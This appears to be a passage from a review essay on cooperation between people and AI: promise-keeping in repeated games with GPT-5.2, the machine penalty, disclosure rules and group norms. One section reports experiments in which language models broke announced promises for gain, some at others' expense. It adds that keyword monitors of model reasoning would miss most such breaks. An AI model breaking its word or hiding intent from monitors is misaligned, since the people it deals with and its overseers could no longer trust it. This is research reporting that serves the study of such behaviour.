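The promises were conditional, such as offering to cooperate as long as the partner does. The speaker then cooperated in 94 per cent of testable cases in the one-chat group and 98 per cent in the group that chatted every round. GPT-5.2 wrote about 418 of the 441 messages containing these promises in the one-chat group and about 510 of 520 in the every-round group. People wrote about 14 of the 558 messages containing threats in the every-round group. Only 108 of the threats came after the partner had defected and given the speaker something to punish, and the speaker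 then defected in 54 of those cases. At least 94 of the 108 came from GPT-5.2, even if they include every threat written by a person.

A rate of 50 per cent also doesn't mean that the chatbot was bluffing, because Anwar and Georgalos looked at what the speaker did immediately after the message. If GPT-5.2 responds to a defection by saying that it will return to cooperation but will match any further defection, and then cooperates, it has done what it announced. Yet the case apparently counts as a threat not carried out. Without chat, GPT-5.2 almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average.

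There is much less evidence on people's own promises. In the every-round group, people stated a rule for their future play to GPT-5.2 only 26 times and followed it 22 times. When people promised or announced to another person that they would cooperate, they did so 85 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent after other messages. A promise between people was therefore only slightly informative, mainly because most people were going to cooperate anyway.

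Messages between people had a median length of two words and never contained a threat or a conditional promise, whereas GPT-5.2 stated a rule, most often tit-for-tat, in 98 per cent of its pre-game conversations. People evidently don't need to spell out what will happen if a partner cheats, perhaps because each assumes the other would be annoyed. They can't assume that of a chatbot, so an explicit rule may partly replace that shared understanding. Stating the rule is a new habit, but it doesn't require a new signal, since anyone who reads English can understand it.

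### Why one conversation was enough

Without chat, people had no way of knowing that their partner was almost certain to cooperate in the first round. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 98 per cent of these games, while only 58 per cent of people did. After one conversation, 92 per cent of people opened with cooperation. With these payoffs and a good chance of another round, mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both last, so a player most needs some idea of which one the partner expects, and a single message can provide it.

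After the first round, GPT-5.2 gave people little reason to reconsider. Cooperation broke down in 27 per cent of games in the one-chat group, 32 per cent in the every-round group and 64 per cent without chat. The person defected first in 82 per cent, 95 per cent and nearly all of these breakdowns, respectively. Talking every round did not make breakdowns rarer than talking once. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further conversation added nothing because there was so little to repair, but more than a quarter of games with chat did break down.

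The paper contrasts this with an earlier experiment between people by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler, in which cooperation rose from 79 per cent with one chat to 90 per cent with chat every round. In that experiment, however, one in ten signals about a partner's choice was wrong, so a player who had cooperated could appear to have defected and need a chance to explain. GPT-5.2's partners always saw its actual choice. The difference between the two studies may therefore be due as much to the errors as to having a machine as a partner.

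The experiment's main limit is that GPT-5.2 nearly always opened cooperatively and rarely defected first, so the results don't show how people respond to a chatbot that breaks its promises, or how long they go on believing it. Other models might behave differently. In research covered in 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say*, OpenAI's models were far more cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma than Google's. A useful next experiment would keep the same conversations but have the chatbot break a promise in, say, one game out of five, and compare how people then treat it with how they treat a person who does the same.

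### When there is no next round

A single round is a harder test of whether talk increases cooperation, because nobody can reward a kept promise or carry out a threat afterwards. Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025), in *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, found that talk still raised cooperation with a language model, as it does between people.

People also respond to the kind of partner a machine presents itself as. *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024) describes one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas in which people first talked with a language model instructed to be selfish, fair or devoted to its partner's interests. Only the fair version overcame the machine penalty. People may feel free to take advantage of a machine that cooperates without conditions. GPT-5.2 usually offered to cooperate for as long as its partner did, which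 is closer to fairness than to devotion and may have helped it.

In an online experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), however, people trusted and cooperated less when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision.

People can also send promises that a machine wrote. *Trust in times of AI* (Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues, 2023) used a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then honour that trust or profit from betraying it. The first player can't verify what the second did. Some participants could not communicate, some could write freely, and some could also send promises written by ChatGPT. Communication increased both trust and trustworthiness. According to Anwar and Georgalos's summary of the results, participants used the AI-written promises more often but believed each one less, which left overall trust about the same as with human messages.

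That discount makes sense if anyone can send a well-worded promise with one click, since the wording then reveals little about the sender. But in Bogliacino and colleagues' game, the machine-written promise still came from a person, who might feel bad about breaking it, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat a promise that a machine has to keep.

### Do language models keep their word when breaking it pays?

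GPT-5.2's record in Anwar and Georgalos's study doesn't show whether making a promise in itself affects what the model does, because keeping its word was usually profitable in games that were likely to continue. A test of this has to make breaking the promise more profitable than keeping it.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine language models would stick to their announcements in six games, each played once in groups of three to five. A model read the rules, what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, and then privately chose what to do. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases. The rates ranged from 29 per cent for a small Qwen model to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5 at 64 per cent.

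The headline figure exaggerates the problem, since many of these departures harmed nobody. In one game, three players fish in a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish between them. Suppose the model announces a catch of five and the others announce three each. If they all keep their word, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Shi and colleagues count it as a lie if the model takes three instead, even though everyone then gets three.

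They therefore separated broken promises by their effect on the group. Models broke their promises 73 per cent of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38 per cent of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. An example of the second case is a game in which three players can each put up to five tokens into a shared pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. A player who promises five tokens and contributes none gains 2.5, while each of the others loses 2.5.

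A rate of 38 per cent is still too high for anyone to rely on an unenforced promise from such a model, but the models didn't choose these promises. Shi and colleagues assigned every announcement so that all the models faced the same choices, and they covered every possible combination, including announcements that no sensible player would make. They argue that models that break an assigned promise would probably break one of their own too. That doesn't follow, because a model that writes its own message can choose to promise only what it already intends to do, though it can also choose a promise in order to mislead. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Samuel Taylor and Benjamin Bergen as evidence that language models misstate their intended actions when that is useful.

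The instructions also encouraged the models to break their word, because they set each model the goal of maximising its own payout and never mentioned honesty. A person given the same instructions might well treat an announcement as part of the game, but the study has no human group for comparison. Still, such instructions are plausible, since a firm that sends an AI delegate to negotiate may well tell it to get the best price and forget to tell it to keep its promises.

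Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the explanations for 20,428 broken announcements. Most explanations from most of the models showed little or no recognition that the choice contradicted an earlier announcement. Shi and colleagues interpret this as careless pursuit of points, not deliberate deceit. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model might have left the announcement out for lack of room. Either way, a monitor that searched a delegate's reasoning for words like "lie" or "betray" would miss most of the broken promises.

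S# selects a strategy and then writes messages that describe it, so its promises are true unless it later switches strategy. A language model's promise has no such link to its next choice. It is only part of the text that the model takes into account, along with the payoffs and its instructions. A developer could remedy this by copying S#'s older design, either by having the model commit to a plan before it writes or by having a separate program compare each action with earlier promises and block any that break them. The other party would still need a reason to believe that the developer had done so, which is one argument for enforceable promises.

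People seem ready to talk with a machine much as they talk with each other, and none of these experiments required them to learn a new signal. In a long relationship, they can also check whether the machine's actions match its words, as GPT-5.2's partners could after every round. A customer who deals only once with an unfamiliar company's agent has no such record, and the agent's promise will sound equally sincere whether or not anything makes the agent keep it.

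## Reciprocity when the partner is known to be a machine

A customer may believe an agent's promise and still see no need to treat the agent well in return. Yet people have long repaid computers to some extent. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon's 2000 review covers the early experiments on politeness and reciprocity towards computers that Yasseri and colleagues cite. In one experiment, a computer helped people search for information, and people then helped either that computer or a different one with a task. They did more work for the computer that had helped them. In another, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when the same computer asked for the rating.

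These experiments compared one computer with another, so they can't show whether people repay a computer as fully as they repay a person. The favours also took little more than a few minutes of effort.

### What a partner is and what people think it is

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that separated the effect of a partner's behaviour from the effect of what people were told the partner was. The 698 participants, recruited online in the United States and Canada, each played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with another person or with S++, the silent predecessor of the talking program S#. About half were told truthfully whether their partner was a person or a machine, and the rest were told the opposite.

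Participants cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with the program and 41 per cent with a person. Calling the partner a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. The paper shows the four groups as curves, without a percentage for each, so the last column below gives rough values, assuming the label lowered cooperation by ten points whether the partner was a program or a person.

| Actual partner | Partner's label | Participants | Cooperation over time | Implied average |
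|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 170 | Declined | 46% |
| Person | Bot | 180 | Declined | 36% |
| Program | Person | 160 | Held steady | 51% |
| Program | Bot | 188 | Held steady | 41% |

A program that passed as a person got more cooperation than a real person did. When people knew it was a program, it got less cooperation than a partner they knew was a person. It caught up only after many rounds, because cooperation between people had declined by then.

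The label had no significant effect in the first round, although Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe the bias against supposed bots as a prejudice that people bring to the game. In the second round, labelling a partner human raised the odds that people would cooperate by about 60 per cent, whatever the partner had just done. Those odds were about 2.7 times as high for a partner who had cooperated in the first round as for one who had defected. People seem to have treated both kinds of partner similarly at first and then treated the supposed bots less generously.

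The program's own learning may have added to the gap, because a program that learns from people who exploit it can become less cooperative. The aspiration level of S++, which works like that of S#, fell further when people knew they were playing with a program, and a lower level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried a simple remedy. They told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat the bot like a human. These participants behaved much like those who had not received this advice.

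### Exploitation instead of distrust

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate but care less about reciprocating. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested both explanations by asking participants to choose a move and predict their partner's. Participants played a single game with an anonymous person or with an AI agent that cooperated as often as people had in the same game. In the first set of experiments, the instructions described the AI as developed to reason similarly to humans.

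The clearest test was a Trust game. The first player can end the game at once, with 30 points for each player, or trust the second player. The second player can then either give each of them 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

| Game and role | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
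| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

Participants' expectations of human and AI partners did not differ significantly in any game. First players in the Trust game were as willing to take a risk on an AI as on a person. Second players, who already knew that their partner had trusted them, were less than half as likely to repay an AI as to repay a person. Distrust can't explain that choice, because the partner had no decisions left to make.

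A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain it either. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner outscores the partner but earns 50 points instead of the 100 they would get by cooperating. People cooperated with the AI about as often as with a person in that game, so they seem to have cared more about earning points than about outscoring their partner.

The evidence is much stronger in the Trust game than in the other games. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests for lower cooperation with machines. With two-sided tests, the difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma would just miss significance and the one in Chicken would be borderline, but the Trust result would remain significant under any reasonable test.

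In a further experiment, participants had less excuse for not sharing, because the partner had already taken a risk that could earn extra money only for the participant. The participant could then take four stars, each worth 50 cents, or keep two and give the partner two. 43 per cent shared with a human partner and 22 per cent with an AI. Those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty when the partner was an AI.

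Brain-imaging research also suggests that people are less emotionally involved with machines. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* summarises studies in which people received unfair offers. A brain region associated with negative emotions responded more strongly when the offer came from a person than from a machine.

Distrust and exploitation call for different remedies. People who distrust a machine should come to trust it as they watch it cooperate. But people who exploit a machine already expect it to cooperate, and more evidence that it will may only reassure them that they can exploit it without consequences. Karpus and colleagues warn that advertising AI as benevolent by default could have this effect.

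These participants may not have done anything wrong. A program cannot benefit from 70 points, so someone who wants to share money with those who can enjoy it has little reason to share with one. In follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. People still exploited the AI in the Trust game, but they may not have cared much about an unnamed institution.

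### Japan and the United States

Guilt about exploiting a machine also varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans in the earlier study. The table shows how often each group cooperated.

| Game and role | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
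|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The Japanese participants also felt less happy about the result. The researchers had expected people in both countries to exploit machines, though perhaps less in Japan.

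The paper calls the phenomenon absent in Japan, which is a little too strong. Among Japanese participants who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61 per cent cooperated with an AI and 69 per cent with a person. The difference is not statistically significant, but a modest penalty for AI partners remains possible. There is better evidence that the penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States (p = 0.008).

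The reason is uncertain. Some researchers point to Japan's animist and Buddhist traditions, in which objects can have souls, but surveys have found that people in Japan view robots less favourably than people in some Western countries do. Each country's participants also came from a single online labour market. Whatever the reason, the American figures can't describe how people in general respond to machines.

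### A smaller share for players labelled AI

When an AI negotiates for someone, that person keeps what it earns. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied what the AI label might cost that person. They analysed the choices of 2,234 people in the United States, who bargained in groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, a group had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players, or all three, could settle the division by agreeing on it for ten seconds. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start and steadily lost value, so delay cost everyone money.

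Every player was human, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Players did not know their own labels, so those labelled AI could not have adjusted their play to match. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of 72.5 pence a round, about 18 per cent less than the 87.9 pence earned by players labelled Human.

A player can earn less by being left out of agreements or by getting a smaller share of them. Players labelled AI were in the final agreement in 83.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 88.2 per cent for those labelled Human. When included, they earned 87.3 pence instead of 99.6. Godazgar and colleagues split the gap by multiplying each difference by the average of the other quantity:

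Exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × £0.935 ≈ £0.044

Worse terms: (0.996 − 0.873) × 0.859 ≈ £0.106

Worse terms therefore account for about 71 per cent of the 15 pence gap, and exclusion for 29 per cent. (The gap is 15.4 pence if each participant, rather than each round, counts equally.) In an earlier experiment with the same bargaining structure, Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues found that women earned less than men mainly because others left them out of agreements. A company that checked only whether its AI delegates were reaching deals would miss most of the penalty found here.

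Players labelled AI were offered less from the start. When players labelled Human faced one opponent with each label, they first offered 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI. Players labelled AI, who didn't know their own label, favoured the Human in a similar way. Even when all three players accepted the deal, those labelled AI got about 12 pence less.

Labelling one player as AI hardly changed the total earned in the bargaining game. Three players together earned an average of about £2.42 a round whether or not one of them was labelled AI. The penalty mostly moved money from the labelled player to the other two, so a negotiation could look efficient while the person behind the AI did badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, defecting against a cooperative machine reduces the total.

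Godazgar and colleagues can't say whether players cared less about an AI's share or expected an AI to accept less, because they didn't separate the two explanations as the Trust game does. Nearly a third of the people who joined a group are also missing from the analysis, and the published counts don't show whether dropping out depended on the labels. The gap is large enough that I would not expect dropout to explain all of it, but its exact size is less certain than random assignment would normally make it.

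### Whether it helps to know who is behind the machine

Half the groups in the bargaining experiment were told that the AI players might be agents trained on human play. The others were told that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent. The gap was 16.0 pence with the first description and 14.8 pence with the second, a difference that chance can easily explain. A test of whether the two gaps were practically the same narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Calling the AI a delegate therefore didn't clearly help, but these results don't rule out a small benefit.

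von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, got a more encouraging result. They reviewed more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines and found that researchers had handled the machine's earnings in very different ways, and often told participants different things about them. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, participants were considerably more generous and reciprocal when they knew that a human would receive the machine's payoff than when they knew that nobody would.

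Two differences in design might reconcile these findings. Von Schenk and colleagues told participants where the money went, whereas Godazgar and colleagues told them only that someone might have delegated the decisions, which makes the beneficiary less prominent. The comparison groups also differed. A participant who hears only that a player is an AI agent may assume that some person or firm benefits anyway, and calling the agent a delegate would then add little. An experiment could test this by explicitly telling some bargainers that the AI's share will go to another participant and others that it will go to nobody.

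The kind of game may also matter, because three people dividing a pot are competing from the start, while someone repaying a favour has a recent kindness to consider. A negotiator may sympathise with the person behind the AI and still open with a low offer.

### What reduces the penalty

If people exploit machines that let them, a machine that expects something in return might do better. The one-shot games with talking language models support this, since the fair models overcame the machine penalty and the selfish and generous ones did not. In the journal version of that study, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and knew whether that partner was a person or a machine.

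No partner came back, so defecting earned more points against either kind of agent, and the points alone can't explain why fairness worked better than generosity. Perhaps the fair agents seemed more like partners to whom one could owe something. According to the 2024 version of the study, even the fair agents gave their own interests slightly more weight than their partner's and occasionally broke their promises. The fair and generous agents differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that broken promises helped.

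Rewards and punishments can also increase cooperation with machines. In a game that Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues reported in 2025, nearly 2,000 people contributed to a shared pool. Letting players either reward or punish one another increased cooperation with supposed machines, but only letting them do both removed the machine penalty. The combination worked unusually well for supposed machines and poorly for supposed humans, so a designer who wants to remove the penalty might choose different rules from one who wants the most cooperation from everyone.

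However, machines may benefit less than people from using these tools. An earlier experiment by Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), reported in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, found that bots gained less trust than people did by helping others or punishing those who failed to help.

### Why some experiments find no penalty

The 2026 chat experiment by Anwar and Georgalos found no machine penalty once people could talk to GPT-5.2. An obvious difference is that people could not talk to their partners in the experiments by Ishowo-Oloko, Karpus and Godazgar and their colleagues. But talk evidently does not always remove the penalty. The generous agents in Wang and colleagues' study could talk, and people still cooperated with them less than with humans. Karpus and colleagues also describe an experiment with a talking robot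 that did not hide that it was a machine. Human-robot pairs cooperated more efficiently than human pairs, but people still cooperated less with the robot than with each other.

A willingness to retaliate isn't always enough either. S++ punished prolonged defection, but people cooperated with it less when they knew it was a program. GPT-5.2 and the fair agents could talk, and GPT-5.2 generally retaliated, while the fair agents didn't cooperate unconditionally. So a machine may need both to retaliate and to explain that it will. This is a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways, including the technology. The program in the 2019 study learned from points, while GPT-5.2 was a fluent chatbot that people probably already knew something about.

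Researchers could test the guess by varying the two properties separately. One group would play with an agent that talks and retaliates, a second with one that only talks, a third with one that only retaliates, and a fourth with one that does neither. The researchers would tell half of each group that the agent was human. If the penalty disappeared only in the first group, the apparent conflict between the studies would be much smaller.

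The answer also depends on the outcome researchers measure. In the Stag Hunt and for first players in the Trust game, cooperation serves a player's own interests if the partner cooperates too, and people treated machines much like humans. The drop in cooperation with machines was largest when a player could profit from a kindness the partner had already shown. In public-goods groups, where individual contributions can be hard to tell apart, some experiments find no clear effect of labeling a partner as a machine. Because the effect varies across these situations, an average would be of little use to a designer.

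### Disclosure as a new norm

One way to avoid the penalty is to hide that the partner is a machine. That looked increasingly possible in 2018, when Google demonstrated Duplex, an automated assistant that made restaurant bookings by phone and added human-sounding hesitations such as "um". Critics called it deceitful, and Google said Duplex would identify itself.

People don't ordinarily have to announce that they are human, so a duty to disclose that a speaker is a machine is new. It is similar to the way an estate agent is expected to make clear that she is acting for the seller, although she is disclosing whom she represents rather than what she is. The turquoise lamp on a driverless car similarly shows that a machine is driving.

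Public disapproval enforced this rule first, and legislators have since written versions of it into law. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, no later than the first interaction. The duty does not apply when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to certain systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. Under the Act's timetable, it has applied since 2 August 2026.

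California's 2018 law on bots, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A clear disclosure protects the operator from liability. The European rule doesn't require an intention to deceive.

Neither rule applies when two software agents deal only with each other, because no person could be misled. But if a tenant in Europe sends an AI delegate to negotiate with a landlord, the landlord will normally have to be told that it is an AI. If the bargaining results carry over to this case, the tenant may pay a higher rent because the landlord knows.

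### Whether disclosure is worth its cost

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues take seriously the case for letting machines hide that they are machines. They compare it with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen so that the jury can't discriminate. Musicians are owed fair treatment, but the researchers see no need to be fair to machines for the machines' own sake. They argue instead that people who value smooth cooperation enough might agree to let machines conceal what they are.

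Consent is the main difficulty. A machine can't ask a customer for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree in advance to be deceived without knowing when it was happening. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues think the people who would be deceived must make that choice. Brent Mittelstadt, quoted by Nature Middle East (2019), would start from a right to know that one is dealing with a machine, at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He also worries that developers pursuing efficiency will neglect the hard-to-measure benefits of dealing with another person.

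Hiding that a bot is a machine could also damage cooperation between people. Karpus and colleagues suggest that if callers can never be sure a voice is human, they may start treating real people as they treat machines. A drop of ten percentage points in cooperation with bots might be worth accepting to avoid that, although nobody has measured how much concealment would change the way people treat each other.

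Defenders of disclosure can add that its negative effects may weaken as people gain experience with machines, but the experiments so far offer limited support. In the 2019 study, the effect of the label did not change significantly over 50 rounds. In the bargaining study, the gap shrank by an estimated 0.4 pence a round, but the margin of error ranges from a fall of 1.2 pence to a rise of 0.4. Over ten rounds, most of the 15-pence gap could have disappeared, or the gap could have grown slightly.

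Fifty rounds with one partner are also a poor substitute for years of dealing with many. Studies in which people choose their partners suggest that they can learn from a machine's record and come to prefer the machine. But people in the United States already expect AI to cooperate and exploit it anyway. If every machine they meet keeps cooperating however it is treated, they may learn that exploitation is safe. Disclosing that a partner is a machine reduces cooperation, and this effect is more likely to shrink if people learn that machines return cooperation and don't tolerate exploitation.

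The wording of a disclosure might also matter. Article 50 requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI, but an agent could add that it is negotiating for a particular tenant, who will pay whatever rent is agreed. The results of von Schenk and colleagues give some reason to think this would help, while those of Godazgar and colleagues suggest that the word "delegate" alone won't. A letting agency could test this by randomly assigning each of its AI negotiators one of the two messages and comparing the rents that landlords offer.

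## Norms in groups that include machines

A landlord who feels little obligation to a tenant's AI agent can offer it worse terms than he would offer a person. In a larger group, people often can't give one member worse terms than the rest. For example, cleaning a shared kitchen benefits every housemate, including one who never washes up.

Economists study this problem with the public goods game. Four players each start a round with 100 tokens and choose how many to put into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes everything, the pool grows from 400 tokens to 600 and each player ends with 150, compared with 100 if nobody contributes. But if three players contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the pool grows from 300 to 450. The contributors end with 112.5 tokens each, and the free-rider, who also kept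 the original 100, ends with 212.5. Each token contributed returns only 0.375 tokens to the person who gave it, so a player who cares only about their own tokens gives nothing.

Direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation in a pair but works badly in a group. Suppose one player gives 40 fewer tokens to punish the free-rider. The free-rider loses 15 tokens, but so does each of the two players who did nothing wrong, and they may cut their own contributions in turn. If players see only the total contributed, they may not even know whom to punish.

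A norm can guide behavior without anyone tracking what each individual does. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, treat a norm as a pair of expectations about what others will do and what they think one ought to do. A player who expects the others to give about half, and to disapprove of anyone who gives less, has a reason to give half. People often contribute more when the rest of the group has done so, though contributions typically fall over successive rounds.

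### One machine among three people

Mutzner and colleagues tested whether such a norm holds when one member of the group is a machine. Three people and one program played ten rounds under the rules above. The screen labelled the program either human or AI. In some groups the program always contributed 100 tokens, in others it matched the group's average from the previous round, and in the rest it contributed nothing. Participants did not know the program's strategy. After each round they saw only their own earnings and the group's total.

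The researchers expected people to contribute less alongside an AI, and they had some reason to. The 2022 paper *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* mentions earlier reports that people behave more selfishly in groups that include machines, although results depend on the situation.

The label made almost no difference to contributions. Of the 236 participants in the analysis, 114 saw the human label and 122 the AI label. With either label, average contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. People who saw the AI label gave an estimated 0.4 tokens less (90 per cent confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more). Because the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two groups behaved alike, Mutzner and colleagues also tested for a gap of 5 tokens or more in either direction, and ruled it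 out (p = 0.004 and p = 0.012).

Recent contributions mattered more than the label. Participants gave 0.28 tokens more for each extra token they had given in the previous round, and 0.14 more for each extra token the others had given.

After the ten rounds, participants played a single Prisoner's Dilemma with someone described as another member of their group. Those who had contributed more were more likely to cooperate, and the label again had no significant effect. Views about the norm were also similar across labels. On a four-point scale, participants rated the social acceptability of contributing nothing at 1.3, 50 tokens at 3.2 and all 100 at about 3.5. The median participant thought that others expected a contribution of 45.6 tokens, slightly more than the 41 tokens people gave.

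The evidence on average contributions is reasonably good, but the true margin of error is probably wider than these figures suggest. Participants played in about 80 groups, and the members of each group reacted to the same totals. The analysis accounts for repeated choices by one person but not for this shared experience. Mutzner and colleagues also added the 5-token test after registering their plans.

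There is less evidence that people followed the group equally closely under both labels. The estimated response to others' contributions was 0.14 with the AI label and 0.12 with the human label. But the confidence interval for the difference is so wide that people in the human-labelled groups might have ignored others' contributions or responded almost twice as strongly as people in the AI-labelled groups.

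Mutzner and colleagues call the equivalence "bounded" mainly because participants saw only group totals and couldn't tell whether a low total was due to the program or to another person. The program's strategy had no significant effect either, but any effect would probably have been small. A program that gives nothing instead of everything lowers the average contribution of a participant's three partners by 33 tokens. If the estimate of 0.14 refers to that average, as the other figures suggest, the participant would give only about 5 tokens less in the next round. People might react much more strongly if they could see that a machine gave nothing.

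The human majority in each group may also matter. A player who contributes a token loses 0.625 and gives each of the other three players 0.375. If one of those three is a machine, the two people still gain 0.75 between them, more than the giver loses. If all three are machines, no other person gains anything. This may help explain why Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues found a machine penalty in their 2025 experiment, where people believed all their partners were machines.

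### When people can see who did what

*Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* reports that people treated machines differently when individual behaviour was visible. Its five studies involved 7,917 people. In the main game, a Helper could split some money with a Beneficiary or keep it all. If the Helper kept it all, a Punisher could give up a quarter of their own money to make the Helper lose half. Finally, a Trustor who knew what the Helper or the Punisher had done could send that player money, which the experimenters tripled, and hope to get some back.

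The table compares games in which the Beneficiary was human with games in which it was a bot. All the other players were human. Extra trust is how much more of their money, in percentage points, Trustors sent to someone who had shared or punished than to someone who had not.

| | Human Beneficiary | Bot Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who punished a refusal to share | 48% | 27% |
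| Extra trust earned by sharing | 54 points | 36 points |
| Extra trust earned by punishing a refusal | 21 points | 5 points |

Trustors sent similar amounts to people who had shared with a bot and people who had shared with a person. But they sent 27 per cent of their money to someone who had refused to share with a bot, compared with 14 per cent to someone who had refused to share with a person.

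When a bot was the Helper, people held it to much the same standard as a person. If it refused to share with a person, they punished it 42 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for a human Helper. Sharing raised trust in bots less than trust in people (45 points against 54), but punishing raised it about as much (19 against 21). So people expected bots to follow the norm, even though it protected bots less than it protected people.

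As in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues, people may have seen little point in giving money to a machine. Participants in a separate survey gave 26 out of 100 to the claim that bots feel a need or desire for money, but 65 to the claim that bots behave as if they preferred to have it. Helpers also explained their choices differently, with 47 per cent mentioning principles such as morality when the Beneficiary was human, compared with 21 per cent when it was a bot.

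Trust also depended on how widely people thought others accepted the norm. In the third study, Trustors estimated how many people agreed that Helpers should share. Those whose estimates were 10 percentage points higher gave about 2.6 points more extra trust to Helpers who shared. Participants generally underestimated agreement, so telling them the actual level might help.

Two further studies tried this. In one, the information increased the extra trust that bots earned by sharing with people, from 44 points to 55. In the other, it increased the extra trust that people earned by sharing with bots, from 37 points to 46. Neither study reproduced the other's result. The researchers also excluded participants who did not believe the information, who made up more than a fifth of those who received it in the second study. The remaining participants may have been more trusting to begin with than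 the comparison group, which had no such information to disbelieve.

### Norms that depend on the machine's role

The machines in these games had no role beyond giving, receiving or punishing. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that the appropriate norms depend on the role an AI fills, such as tutor, assistant or companion. It gives the example of a lonely, depressed user who tells a chatbot that she has nobody to talk to. The chatbot says that it can't discuss her personal life and suggests that she look for help elsewhere. This reply would seem like a serious fault in a mental health app, but it might seem a sensible limit in a maths tutor.

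Earp and colleagues distinguish four functions of human relationships: care (responding to another person's needs), transaction (exchanging benefits), hierarchy (one person directing another) and mating (romantic and sexual relationships). Each relationship combines these functions differently. Close friends care for each other without keeping a strict account of favours, while a shopkeeper may expect payment before handing over goods. A boss may give an employee orders, but not the reverse.

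Human norms assume that both parties have needs and interests. An AI probably has no conscious experience, as Earp and colleagues point out, and it doesn't get tired. Care between friends normally goes both ways and has natural limits, because a friend needs sleep and has troubles of her own. A companion chatbot is available at any hour and needs nothing in return. That may be comforting, but Earp and colleagues worry that it could also encourage dependence, or expectations that no human friend could meet. In a hierarchy, many limits on a boss's orders exist to protect the employee's rest and dignity, which an AI assistant may not need.

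The company that provides the AI complicates transactions, and Earp and colleagues treat it as a third party to the relationship. A user who pays for an AI tutor is paying the company, which can change how the tutor behaves. A human tutor may also have an employer, but the employer can't suddenly change her personality.

Earp and colleagues therefore want designers, users and regulators to shape norms for each type of relationship that reflect these differences. Their argument suggests some rules that people would rarely need with each other. A companion app might have to suggest a break after several hours, since it will never need one itself. Its provider might have to warn users before changing a personality they have grown attached to. A maths tutor, by contrast, could mostly follow the norms that already apply to human tutors.

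The group experiments provide little evidence for or against this theoretical framework because they did not vary the machine's role. Mutzner and colleagues' participants regarded the AI as trustworthy and part of the team, but saw it more as a tool than a teammate. An experiment could test whether the role changes what people think they owe the machine by describing the same program as a colleague to some groups and as equipment to others.

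### Conventions among language models

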